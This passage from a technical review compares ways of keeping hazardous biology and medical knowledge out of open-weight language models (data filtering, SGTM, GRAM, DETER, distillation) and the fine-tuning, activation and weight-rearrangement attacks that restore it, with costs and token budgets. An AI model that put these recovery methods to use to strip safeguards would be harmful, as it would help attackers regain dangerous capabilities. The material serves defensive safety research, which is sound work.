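Filtering seems to be durable only when it targets knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models of Maini and colleagues and found that variants of the model filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole area of science or engineering makes safeguards more durable, but filtering for simple propensities or niche scientific topics does not.

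### Attacks on internal activations

Someone with the weights can also change the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations at five layers that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while the model answered the rest of the benchmark.

This attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training held up better. It was the only tampering test in which filtering did not perform best. On the Cloze questions, however, the filtered models held up best, so the attack probably taught the models to exploit clues in the answer options rather than uncovering hidden knowledge.

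Filtered models that also had circuit breaking were more resistant to this attack, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. The extra protection is fragile in an open-weight model, since fine-tuning on WikiText undid circuit breaking in an unfiltered model. An attacker could presumably remove it by fine-tuning and then disturb the activations. O'Brien and colleagues did not test that sequence, but a comparable combination of fine-tuning and supplied text defeated every model they tried it on.

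### False documents and distillation

A model with false beliefs about biology might slow an attacker down more than one that merely lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their models wrong biology by mixing altered documents into the last phase of pretraining. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and kept returning to school-level cell biology.

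Filtered models that were also trained on the false documents seemed to learn a little more slowly under attack, but the team found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The extra training often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. False facts should not help a model answer correctly, so the researchers suspect that reading biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. They also think that the false documents didn't give the models a consistent false account to learn, because each paper was rewritten separately.

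In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues apply unlearning to a model and then distill it, which means training a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned one (the teacher). The student starts from random weights, so knowledge that the teacher still holds but no longer expresses has no obvious route into it. The student could therefore come close to lacking knowledge that the teacher only suppresses.

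According to Rathi and Radford, a student of this kind can match a model trained only on harmless data. But the experiments were small. O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and that the attacks lasted at most 500 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in their own. The approach also gives up the main advantage of unlearning, that the developer doesn't have to train the model again.

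### DETER: training against the subject during pretraining

DETER, a method by Glarou and Jaggi, uses some of the documents removed by filtering as negative examples during pretraining. It works as follows when the subject is medicine.

1. A classifier ranks the documents in a collection of educational web pages by how medical they are, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until 20% of all tokens are gone.
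2. The developer sets aside the most medical quarter of the removed text, equal to 5% of the original collection.
3. The model trains on the remaining 80% in the ordinary way, but once every 50 steps it takes an additional step of gradient ascent on the text set aside.

Schematically, the additional step is

θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical

where η is the current step size of ordinary training and c sets how hard the additional step pushes. Glarou and Jaggi used a c of 5, lowered to 3 for their largest model. The additional steps add about 2% to the computation. Memory use rises by between a third and a half, because the training algorithm keeps a separate record of its past adjustments for each kind of step.

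The attacker fine-tuned each finished model on PubMed papers until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of a model trained on the unfiltered collection. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions, averaged over three runs of the attack.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
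| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so their figures measure what unlearning adds to filtering. RMU appears to beat document filtering in these figures, but this does not contradict Shilov and colleagues. Unlearning added little, because the treated model's loss on medicine fell steeply at the start of the attack and soon approached the level of filtering alone. DETER's loss fell more gradually.

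DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest models to twentyfold in the largest. The damage to other subjects was modest. In the largest model, DETER raised loss on general text by only 0.01 relative to the unfiltered model. It raised loss on the correct answers to biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone and 1.13 for filtering followed by RMU. Most of DETER's damage to biology therefore comes from the filter.

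Gradient ascent works surprisingly well here, given that it tends to wreck models when developers apply it after training. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other objectives in its place on models with 113 million parameters, including entropy maximization, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general loss. They suggest that ordinary pretraining keeps repairing the damage each ascent step does outside medicine, so an objective that only raises the loss on medical text is enough.

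Starting the additional steps 60% of the way through pretraining raised the resistance of the 521-million-parameter model from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering. However, the late start did more harm to biology, raising the loss there by 1.02 instead of 0.70. In the smallest models, DETER made medicine harder to relearn even without filtering, but combining it with filtering gave much more resistance for the same reduction in general ability.

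These results come from a single pretraining run per setting, and the setting changed at the largest size, so the growth with scale is not firmly established. The choice of measure matters more. Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest sizes to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or about 16 million tokens for the billion-parameter model, and also tracked loss on the correct answers to medical questions. By the end, DETER was still ahead of document filtering on that measure, but no longer ahead of token filtering. Its ninefold lead over token filtering at a billion parameters therefore applies to the time needed to reach a certain loss on PubMed papers, and may not apply to medical knowledge in general.

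The contrast between suppression and absence does not explain why the DETER model takes twenty times longer to teach medicine. If filtering had already kept most medical knowledge out, the model must differ in some way other than what it knows. Training against medical text may have removed what the filter missed, or it may have arranged the weights so that medicine is harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi do not determine which.

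### Why the budgets cannot be ranked

One way to compare the attacks is to express each as a share of the tokens in pretraining.

| Experiment | Attack tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share | State at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% | Attack ended |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter or SGTM | 92 million | 3.7 billion | 2.5% | Recovered |
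| Roland and colleagues, GRAM | 0.5 million | 16 billion | 0.003% | Attack ended |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 0.10 million | 21 billion | 0.0005% | Recovered |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 2.09 million | 21 billion | 0.010% | Recovered |

In the table, filtering appears 5,000 times as durable in Shilov's experiment as in Glarou and Jaggi's. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two teams set up the test, since the filters themselves do not differ that much.

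In Shilov's experiment, the ordinary model learned biology from Wikipedia, which was also used for the test and the attack. Glarou and Jaggi's ordinary model learned medicine from educational web pages, but their test and attack used research papers. Research papers have their own layout, abbreviations and phrasing, and a model can lower its loss on them considerably by learning these features before it has learned much medicine. The ordinary model had far less practice with research papers, so its loss was easier to match. Glarou and Jaggi do not discuss this possibility, but it would help explain how a filtered model could catch up after 100,000 tokens, roughly one book.

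The experiments also differed in how finely they measured recovery and how heavily the researchers tuned the attacks. Each step in Shilov's attack used about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the total that undid filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. Shilov's test therefore could not have detected such a quick recovery, even if one had been possible. Glarou and Jaggi had also tuned their attack for the quickest recovery, and such a search tends to find attacks that need far fewer tokens than a single fixed procedure does.

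O'Brien's figure is the amount of text the team had fine-tuned on when it stopped, so it isn't a recovery budget. The filtered models had not caught up by then, and might have needed somewhat more text or a great deal more. The tests also differed. O'Brien's team used a multiple-choice score, which depends on particular facts, whereas loss is averaged over every word of a text, and most of those words have little to do with biology.

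Even the percentages can mislead, since they depend on the size of the original corpus. If O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which would be closer to commercial practice, their attack would have been 0.006% of the corpus instead of 0.06%, even though it used the same number of tokens.

Comparisons within one experiment avoid these problems. Fine-tuning overcame unlearning about seven times sooner than filtering in Shilov's experiment, ten times sooner in Rathi and Radford's, and more than ten times sooner in O'Brien's. This agreement is reassuring because the three teams' methods differed in many other ways. However, the ratios can't be combined to show that DETER is 140 times as durable as RMU, because no one has tested the two against the same attacker from the same starting point.

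### What the attacks cost in hours and money

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran on two H200 processors for about 17 hours, or 34 processor-hours. This would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Pretraining one of these models took several hundred times as many processor-hours.

The other attacks would have needed even less computation. By a standard approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Shilov's attack on SGTM, counting the text on other subjects that made up half the mixture, needs about a forty-fifth of the computation of O'Brien's, or 45 minutes on one processor working at the same speed. Restoring Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model would take about six seconds, and restoring the one treated with DETER about two minutes. Real times would be longer, because small models use a large processor less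 efficiently and because the attacker has to try several settings. But DETER's twentyfold gain in resistance makes little difference if an attacker still needs only minutes.

The attack costs more on larger models. If the same 305 million tokens were enough for a 70-billion-parameter model, the attack would take about 340 processor-hours and cost around $1,000 at the same hourly price. A larger model might need less text, because it learns more from each example, or more, because it has more missing knowledge to recover. These experiments can't show which, but the cost of computing alone is unlikely to stop a serious attacker.

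O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computation, and require a good deal of expert help. How well filtering protects against an attacker in position 5 therefore depends heavily on how hard the removed text is to find elsewhere. Filtering a pretraining corpus also leaves the developer with a ready-made collection of such text, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

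## Missed documents, entangled subjects and model size

Localize-then-delete should work better than filtering when a classifier misses hazardous documents, because absorption directs much of what the model learns from them into the marked weights. Its developers have tested this by deliberately withholding labels. The advantage over filtering is largest when the classifier is poor, but the model also loses some knowledge of other subjects.

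### Two kinds of classifier error

The keyword search that O'Brien and colleagues tested caught 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). A developer who discards everything it flags therefore loses 56 harmless documents for every 44 hazardous ones removed, and still misses 2% of the hazardous documents.

Hazardous text was far more common in the test set than it probably is on the web. If one in a thousand of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining collection were hazardous, a search with the same recall would miss about 8,000 hazardous documents, or roughly 10 million tokens at the collection's average document length. The search flagged about 35 million documents, almost 99% of which would be harmless at that rate.

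O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests, though they warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways those tests don't measure. The model seems to have learned little from the documents the filter missed, since the strongly filtered model scored about chance on the Cloze questions. The team expects that engineering can improve the classifiers and that classifier errors don't inherently limit filtering.

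Shilov and colleagues are less confident, because good labels are expensive at this scale and hazardous passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a much larger model might learn a good deal from a few thousand missed documents, even though a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from them.

### How absorption works

In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, the reserved weights first learn to predict Spanish from labelled stories. When the model then processes an unlabelled Spanish story, those weights already affect its predictions strongly, so their gradients are large and the update specializes them further. Words that the reserved weights help to predict correctly add little to the loss, which probably leaves the general weights with less to learn.

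To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran new stories, treated as unlabelled, through a model that had been trained with perfect labels. They measured the size of each gradient relative to the size of the weights it would change. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general ones, and English stories did the reverse.

The general weights, however, received gradients of similar size from both languages. Other tests showed that they learned very little Spanish from unlabelled Spanish text, so gradient size alone does not determine how much they learn. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too. They also took their measurement from a model whose reserved weights had already specialized, so it provides little evidence about unlabelled documents encountered early in training.

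### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the general weights learned from missed documents. They trained a 64-million-parameter SGTM model on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish ones, and withheld the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. After they deleted the reserved weights, the SGTM model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

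Leakage is the ratio of these two amounts of text:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 1 in 149

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on every document the filter misses. A filter would need a recall of 99.87% to leave only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens in the training data. With a recall of 80%, SGTM did as well as that filter. When the researchers withheld up to 40% of the labels, leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02.

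Leakage compares amounts of text, so a value of 0.0067 does not mean the model kept 0.67% of its Spanish. A model learns more from its first million tokens of a language than from its hundredth million. The true leakage may also be somewhat higher because, for simplicity, the researchers skipped a correction they made in their other experiments. Deletion can leave extremely low probabilities on some words, and these inflate the loss without reflecting lost knowledge. If the uncorrected loss on Spanish was inflated in this way, the SGTM model would appear to have learned from less text than it did.

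The experiment favoured absorption in other ways. Spanish has largely its own vocabulary and made up about 60% of the training text, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its words with harmless biology and is rare. The researchers also withheld labels at random, so every missed story resembled many labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that differ from its training examples, such as a laboratory protocol in a forum post, and the reserved weights may respond only weakly to those.

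The classifier must also leave documents unlabelled when its confidence is low. All the missed Spanish stories went into the unlabelled data. If a classifier had labelled them harmless, SGTM would have switched off the reserved weights while training on them, and only the general weights could have learned from them. A developer therefore needs a set of documents that is reliably free of the hazardous subject. Shilov and colleagues used a quarter of the English text as this set, and a tenth in a later experiment.

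In that later experiment, they varied the share of Spanish text that the classifier caught and the share of English text that it wrongly flagged. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every setting except perfect recall, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. It also left the model worse at English in most cases. This harm was greatest when the classifier was accurate, which was also when SGTM had the smallest advantage in removing Spanish.

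When only 1% of the Spanish text was missed, the finished SGTM model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. It was worse at Spanish than the filtered model at that point, and almost as bad as a model trained with a perfect filter. SGTM can therefore remove more than filtering does even with a good classifier, but a developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth losing the equivalent of a fifth of the training run in English ability.

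### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues ran a harsher test of missing labels, using more realistic subjects. They trained 400-million-parameter models on general text and the same four restricted subjects as in their main experiment, and withheld the labels from half of all the text. On an unlabelled batch, GRAM switched on every module and let every weight change. The filter treated unlabelled text as general, so half of the restricted text stayed in the training data.

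With all modules off, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. The ratios on general text were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. The researchers trained three models with each method, and the gap on the removed subjects was far larger than the variation between runs.

With a ratio of 0.60, GRAM may have come close to full removal with only half the labels. In a separate comparison with complete labels, a 200-million-parameter model whose core had never trained on the restricted subjects still scored 0.61. Much of what lowers a model's loss on a virology paper is ordinary English and the conventions of scientific writing, which it can learn from other text. Low-rank adapters, which had matched GRAM when every label was present, did no better than filtering here, because their shared base model had also trained on the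 unlabelled text.

Roland and colleagues had to change the design to get this result. They shrank each module from 10% of the width of an ordinary model's MLP to 1.25%, and made the core slightly smaller. They report results only with every module off, so it is unclear whether the small modules would still give trusted users good virology knowledge after training with so many missing labels.

### Noisy labels and token filtering

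Token filtering is also sensitive to labelling errors. Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier, which was 89% accurate, and flipped a share r of them at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. The resulting error rate is

e = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

where a is the original accuracy. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level and found that even small increases in error made an accurate filter much less effective. Once the labels were already poor, further errors mattered less.

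A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it marks a token as medical on weaker evidence. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with some of the other text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. In the experiments, lower thresholds gave a better balance between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge as the models grew. They also made models of the same size worse at everything, so this remedy requires more training compute.

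Token classifiers can learn from crude labels. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the sentence or document containing it, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on separate labels for each token. They also trained large classifiers on labels from small, inaccurate ones. The large token classifier became more accurate than the small one that labelled its data, but the large document classifier did not.

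This gives developers another way to handle imperfect labels, without special weights in the model. None of these experiments compares token filtering directly with SGTM or GRAM, which were tested against filters that remove whole documents. Localize-then-delete might lose some of its advantage against a good token filter, especially when hazardous passages are scattered through otherwise useful documents.

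### Harm to neighbouring subjects

Removing a subject can damage related ones even if the developer keeps all the text about them. Shilov and colleagues measured this in their Wikipedia experiment, in which an existing classifier assigned each article to one topic. The table gives their results as compute ratios, which they estimated from ordinary models of four sizes. Low values are good for biology, and high values are good for the other subjects.

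| Treatment | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at the related sciences. The strict filter also removed articles on those sciences and made the model much worse at them. Both filtered models became better at general knowledge because the compute saved on biology went to training on other articles.

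For a developer who wants to keep medicine and chemistry, SGTM is clearly better than the strict filter, and it also removed more biology. The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is harder, because SGTM lowered the ratio for biology from 0.05 to 0.01 but also lowered the ratio for related sciences from 0.93 to 0.62. Shilov and colleagues point out that whenever the two models were equally good at related sciences during training, SGTM was worse at biology. A developer who compares the finished models may still prefer the weak filter. Repeating the experiment with military topics gave similar results.

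Unlike the tests with withheld labels, this experiment involved a real classifier's mistakes, but the same classifier also chose the biology test articles. If it systematically put some kind of biology under medicine, the loss on biology would not show whether the model had learned that kind. The experiment therefore gives only partial evidence about the documents that a classifier is most likely to miss.

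In GRAM, developers can adjust this trade-off through p_as, the probability that text on a restricted subject also changes the core. Roland and colleagues varied p_as in 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, with four story topics restricted. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. The core had evidently learned something from the restricted stories that helped with the general ones.

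### The cost of several versions

A developer who wants a single filtered model needs only one training run. SGTM would add a compute penalty, which Shilov and colleagues put at 5% in one part of their paper and 6% in another. The penalty is worth accepting only if the classifier misses enough text for SGTM's better removal to matter.

When different users need different versions of a model, GRAM can provide them from a single training run. In the comparison by Roland and colleagues, that run replaced five filtering runs and took the same total compute as training one ordinary model. Its four modules can each be on or off, which in principle gives 16 combinations. Virology performance stayed about the same when the other three modules were also on, although the model had never trained with all four on together. Low-rank adapters interfered with one another when the researchers combined them.

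In small experiments with children's stories, adding modules did not quickly degrade the model. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20, the compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88. The ratio on removed topics was between 0.65 and 0.74 and rose modestly as the number of topics grew. The researchers had divided a fixed amount of restricted text among more topics, so each module had less to learn from.

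One SGTM run can also produce two versions of a model, the full version before deletion and another after it, but the settings that remove biology best make the full version poor. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full version had a biology compute ratio of only 0.15. Shilov and colleagues raised it to 0.70 by reserving more neurons and letting biology text change some shared weights. Deletion then left a ratio of 0.12, a less thorough removal than the weak filter's 0.05.

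Filtering also does not always require a full training run for each version. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. They suggest that a developer could train a filtered model first and then teach it the missing subject fairly efficiently, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. The developer would still have to store and serve a separate model, unless the added knowledge were stored in an adapter.

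A developer can switch GRAM's modules on or off for each user of a hosted model, but has to leave them out of any published file. One training run can still produce both versions, with the developer publishing the core and keeping the full model on its own servers. The modules would then be worth stealing, because anyone who obtained one could attach it to the published core. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, which take up about 100 megabytes in a common storage format. A developer with no plans to serve the restricted subjects could avoid the risk of theft by destroying the modules.

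### Trends with model size

Roland and colleagues trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both filtering and GRAM, while the ratio on general text stayed nearly level. The researchers think this is because small models improve on virology mainly by learning ordinary language, which a filtered model learns too. A larger unfiltered model learns more of the virology itself, so a filtered model falls further behind it.

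The trend is less certain at the largest sizes. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, they also changed how training combined gradients from different batches, which made GRAM's virology module better than the trend predicted. More importantly, these runs had complete labels, so they don't test the effect of missed documents. The test with half the labels missing used only 400-million-parameter models.

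The direct evidence on missed documents at different model sizes comes from SGTM. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues kept the number of reserved heads and neurons fixed, so the reserved share shrank as the models grew. The fall in leakage is encouraging, but the largest model was about a hundred times smaller than those of O'Brien's team, which are small by commercial standards.

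Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. For models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, while the document-filtered model matched one trained with about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because by a standard rule even the smallest ordinary model would have used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. Loss may also exaggerate the difference between the two methods, since token filtering directly prevents the model from learning to predict medical words.

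These trends could reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous abilities from the few examples that pass the filter. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, larger models would require more accurate classifiers. But teaching a science is different from planting a behaviour, and may take many documents on different points. No experiment here shows how many missed virology papers would give a frontier model useful knowledge.

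### Which hazards can be separated

All these methods require a developer to distinguish text that contributes to the hazard from text that does not. This is easiest for precise knowledge, such as which mutations change a particular virus, because the papers that report it use recognisable terms. It is much harder for propensities such as toxicity, because a model can produce insults using words that are common in ordinary text.

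Two earlier teams found that training on some harmful text could make a model easier to keep safe, and suggested that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explanation applies to how a model tends to behave, but not to its knowledge of scientific and engineering facts.

They do not discuss hacking skill, which seems to fall between the two. A developer could filter out the documents that describe a known vulnerability, because its details are precise. Finding a new vulnerability depends on reading code, understanding how programs fail and testing ideas patiently, skills that good programmers also need. A model could learn them from millions of harmless programs and discussions of bugs. Removing all that text would ruin the model for programming, and removing only the text about attacks might leave most of the skill in place.

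Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on research papers about security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, while the core trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. With the module off, the model became worse at predicting the words of such papers. The researchers did not test whether it also became worse at finding or exploiting software flaws, so the result does not settle whether that ability can be removed this way. They acknowledge that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous capability that overlaps heavily with useful ones.

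Rathi and Radford identify a related weakness in classifiers, which select text that looks related to a dangerous subject rather than text that improves the dangerous capability. Some text that improves the capability may contain none of the relevant facts. They suggest estimating how much each piece of text affects the capability and filtering on that basis. For computer intrusion, this method might well select ordinary programming text that the developer wants to keep. Better labels would then identify that text more clearly, but the developer would still have to choose between keeping it and removing the capability.

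## Whether removing information guarantees slow relearning

Suppose a developer used an error-free classifier to remove every hazardous document before pretraining. The natural expectation that the resulting model would resist fine-tuning rests on three premises.

1. Filtering leaves nothing from the hazardous text in the weights.
2. Fine-tuning cannot bring out knowledge that the weights do not contain, so an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch.
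3. Teaching a model from scratch is slow.

O'Brien and colleagues began with a similar hypothesis, and their filtered models did resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But this result for one set of models cannot show that absent knowledge is always slow to learn. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) deny that the third premise holds in general. They describe a model that contains no information about a task and learns it in one step. They also argue that the resistance O'Brien's team measured came from how the weights happened to be arranged.

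### The wrapper hypothesis

A parallel argument explains why post-training unlearning is so easy to undo. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes the abilities a model acquired in pretraining. It usually adds a small transformation on top of an ability, which they call a wrapper, so an attacker only has to undo the wrapper to recover the ability.

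The main experiments used small models that counted letters in strings. Pretraining taught a model mostly to count the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, on strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model seems to have done this by counting the a's and adding one. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old skill and weakened the new one, and a simple classifier could still predict the number of a's from the model's activations. When the researchers fine-tuned such models to count a's again, they needed at most about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b's. With a higher learning rate, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation too, instead of only adding a wrapper around it.

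Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing twists. After this fine-tuning, two of the six models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a model that had never been trained on twists. After 300 steps of training on twists, the two fine-tuned models wrote them in 69% and 81% of stories, compared with 44% for the model that had not seen twists before. By 3,000 steps the difference had largely disappeared. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories.

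The hypothesis would explain why fine-tuning on ten unrelated passages, or deleting a few weights, restored most of an RMU model's score.

### Same outputs, different speeds

If unlearning leaves the old knowledge in place, two models could behave identically and still relearn at different speeds. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another trained on only the English. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Then they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to reproduce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the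 English-only model. A similar experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern.

This supports the intuitive argument, because only the model that had once learned Korean relearned it quickly. It also means that a model's outputs do not determine how fast it learns.

Unlearned models do not always recover forgotten material quickly. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the forget data, after showing each model five of the forgotten examples. Models treated with the unlearning methods SSD and POUR-D reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than the retrained models did, but a model treated with Amnesiac did not recover within the budget.

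Some researchers nevertheless treat fast recovery as proof that the knowledge was still there. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a model that had been edited to stop producing a memorized secret, and the model produced the secret again after one training step on it. The paper concludes that a secret that returns so fast was never removed. But the unedited model needed two steps in the same test, so speed is a poor measure of what each model retained. A classifier reading the edited model's activations could still detect the secret perfectly, which is better evidence that the secret remained.

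### Mutual information and recovery time

To test the third premise mathematically, Rosati and colleagues need a measure of what a model contains and a measure of how long it takes to learn. For the first they use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A | B) is the entropy of A that remains once B is known. If a question has four equally likely answers, the entropy of the answer is 2 bits. Weights that reveal the answer have 2 bits of mutual information with it, weights that rule out two of the options have 1 bit, and weights that reveal nothing have none.

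They apply this measure in two ways. For filtering, A is the set of removed documents and B is the weights. If the filter is perfect and the remaining text is independent of the removed documents, the mutual information is zero. The model may still know something useful about the subject, because it may have learned closely related material from harmless text. For unlearning, A is the correct answer and B is the model's internal representation of the question. The mutual information is zero only if no classifier, however powerful, could predict the answer better with that representation than without it.

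Recovery time is the number of updates an attacker needs to bring the loss on a chosen dataset down to a threshold ε:

τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

where θₜ stands for the weights after t updates. It depends on the attack as well as the model, including the step size and which weights the attacker trains. A guarantee based on mutual information would take the form "every model with this little information needs at least B updates". Rosati and colleagues set out to show that no useful B exists.

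### One parameter, one step

Their simplest example has a single weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer Y is always equal to X, and the model outputs aX. At release a is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the input, and it has no mutual information with the answer. The loss is

L = ½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

which is ½ at release. The gradient is a − 1, or −1. An attacker who takes one step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.

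The example also applies to filtering. The developer could start a at 0 and never train it on hazardous data, while a separate weight learns the harmless tasks. The released weights then contain nothing from the hazardous data, yet recovery takes one update. Any lower bound on relearning time that holds for all models with zero mutual information therefore cannot exceed one update. The number of updates also depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 1, reducing the loss to 1% of its starting value takes 22 updates.

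Adding a second weight shows how two models can compute the same function and learn at different speeds. The model now outputs abX, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The output is always 0 when (a, b) is (0, 1) or (0, 0). From (0, 1), the gradient is −1 for a and 0 for b, so one step of size 1 moves the weights to (1, 1) and reduces the loss to 0. From (0, 0), both gradients are 0 and the model never learns. From (0, 0.1), the model learns more slowly than from (0, 1), because the first step moves the weights only to (0.1, 0.1) and raises ab from 0 to 0.01.

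Large networks also have many weight settings that compute the same function. Switching between them doesn't change the outputs or their mutual information with the answer, but it can change the gradients. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee based only on information has to hold for the fastest-learning one the attacker can reach.

A model can also retain all the information yet relearn almost no faster than if it had none. Suppose a model with one weight trains once, with step size 0.1, on a hazardous example whose label is +1 or −1, then takes 50 harmless steps that each shrink the weight by 10%. The weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still matches the label, but relearning with the same step size and 1% target takes 22 updates, as many as starting from a weight of 0.

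Rosati and colleagues found a less artificial case in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that they trained to sort news articles into four topics. They unlearned two of the topics and measured how long the model took to relearn them. It needed 252 updates on average, while the same pretrained network that had not been trained on the news topics needed 75. The wrapper hypothesis would predict the opposite, although the comparison is imperfect because the network without news training was also far worse at the two retained topics. Rearranging the weights of one unlearned model without changing its outputs cut relearning from 280 updates to 25.

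These examples show that the third premise is not always true, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a model could learn virology. In the one-weight model, the attacker has to teach only one simple rule, and a single example is enough to learn it. A science like virology also contains thousands of particular facts that can't be derived from a rule. A filtered model might learn general methods quickly from related biology but still need to see each of those facts.

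### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues tested their argument on two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, one unfiltered and one strongly filtered. They changed each model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same, then fine-tuned every version on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio and tested it on another 100. Each run had 293 updates, and accuracies are means of three runs. The last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

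| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rearranged to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rearranged to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After the change, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Slowing learning in the unfiltered model, which had trained on all the hazardous text, made it look more resistant than the filtered model as released. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien's team reported is an artifact of how the weights represent the model, and that filtering itself may have little or no effect.

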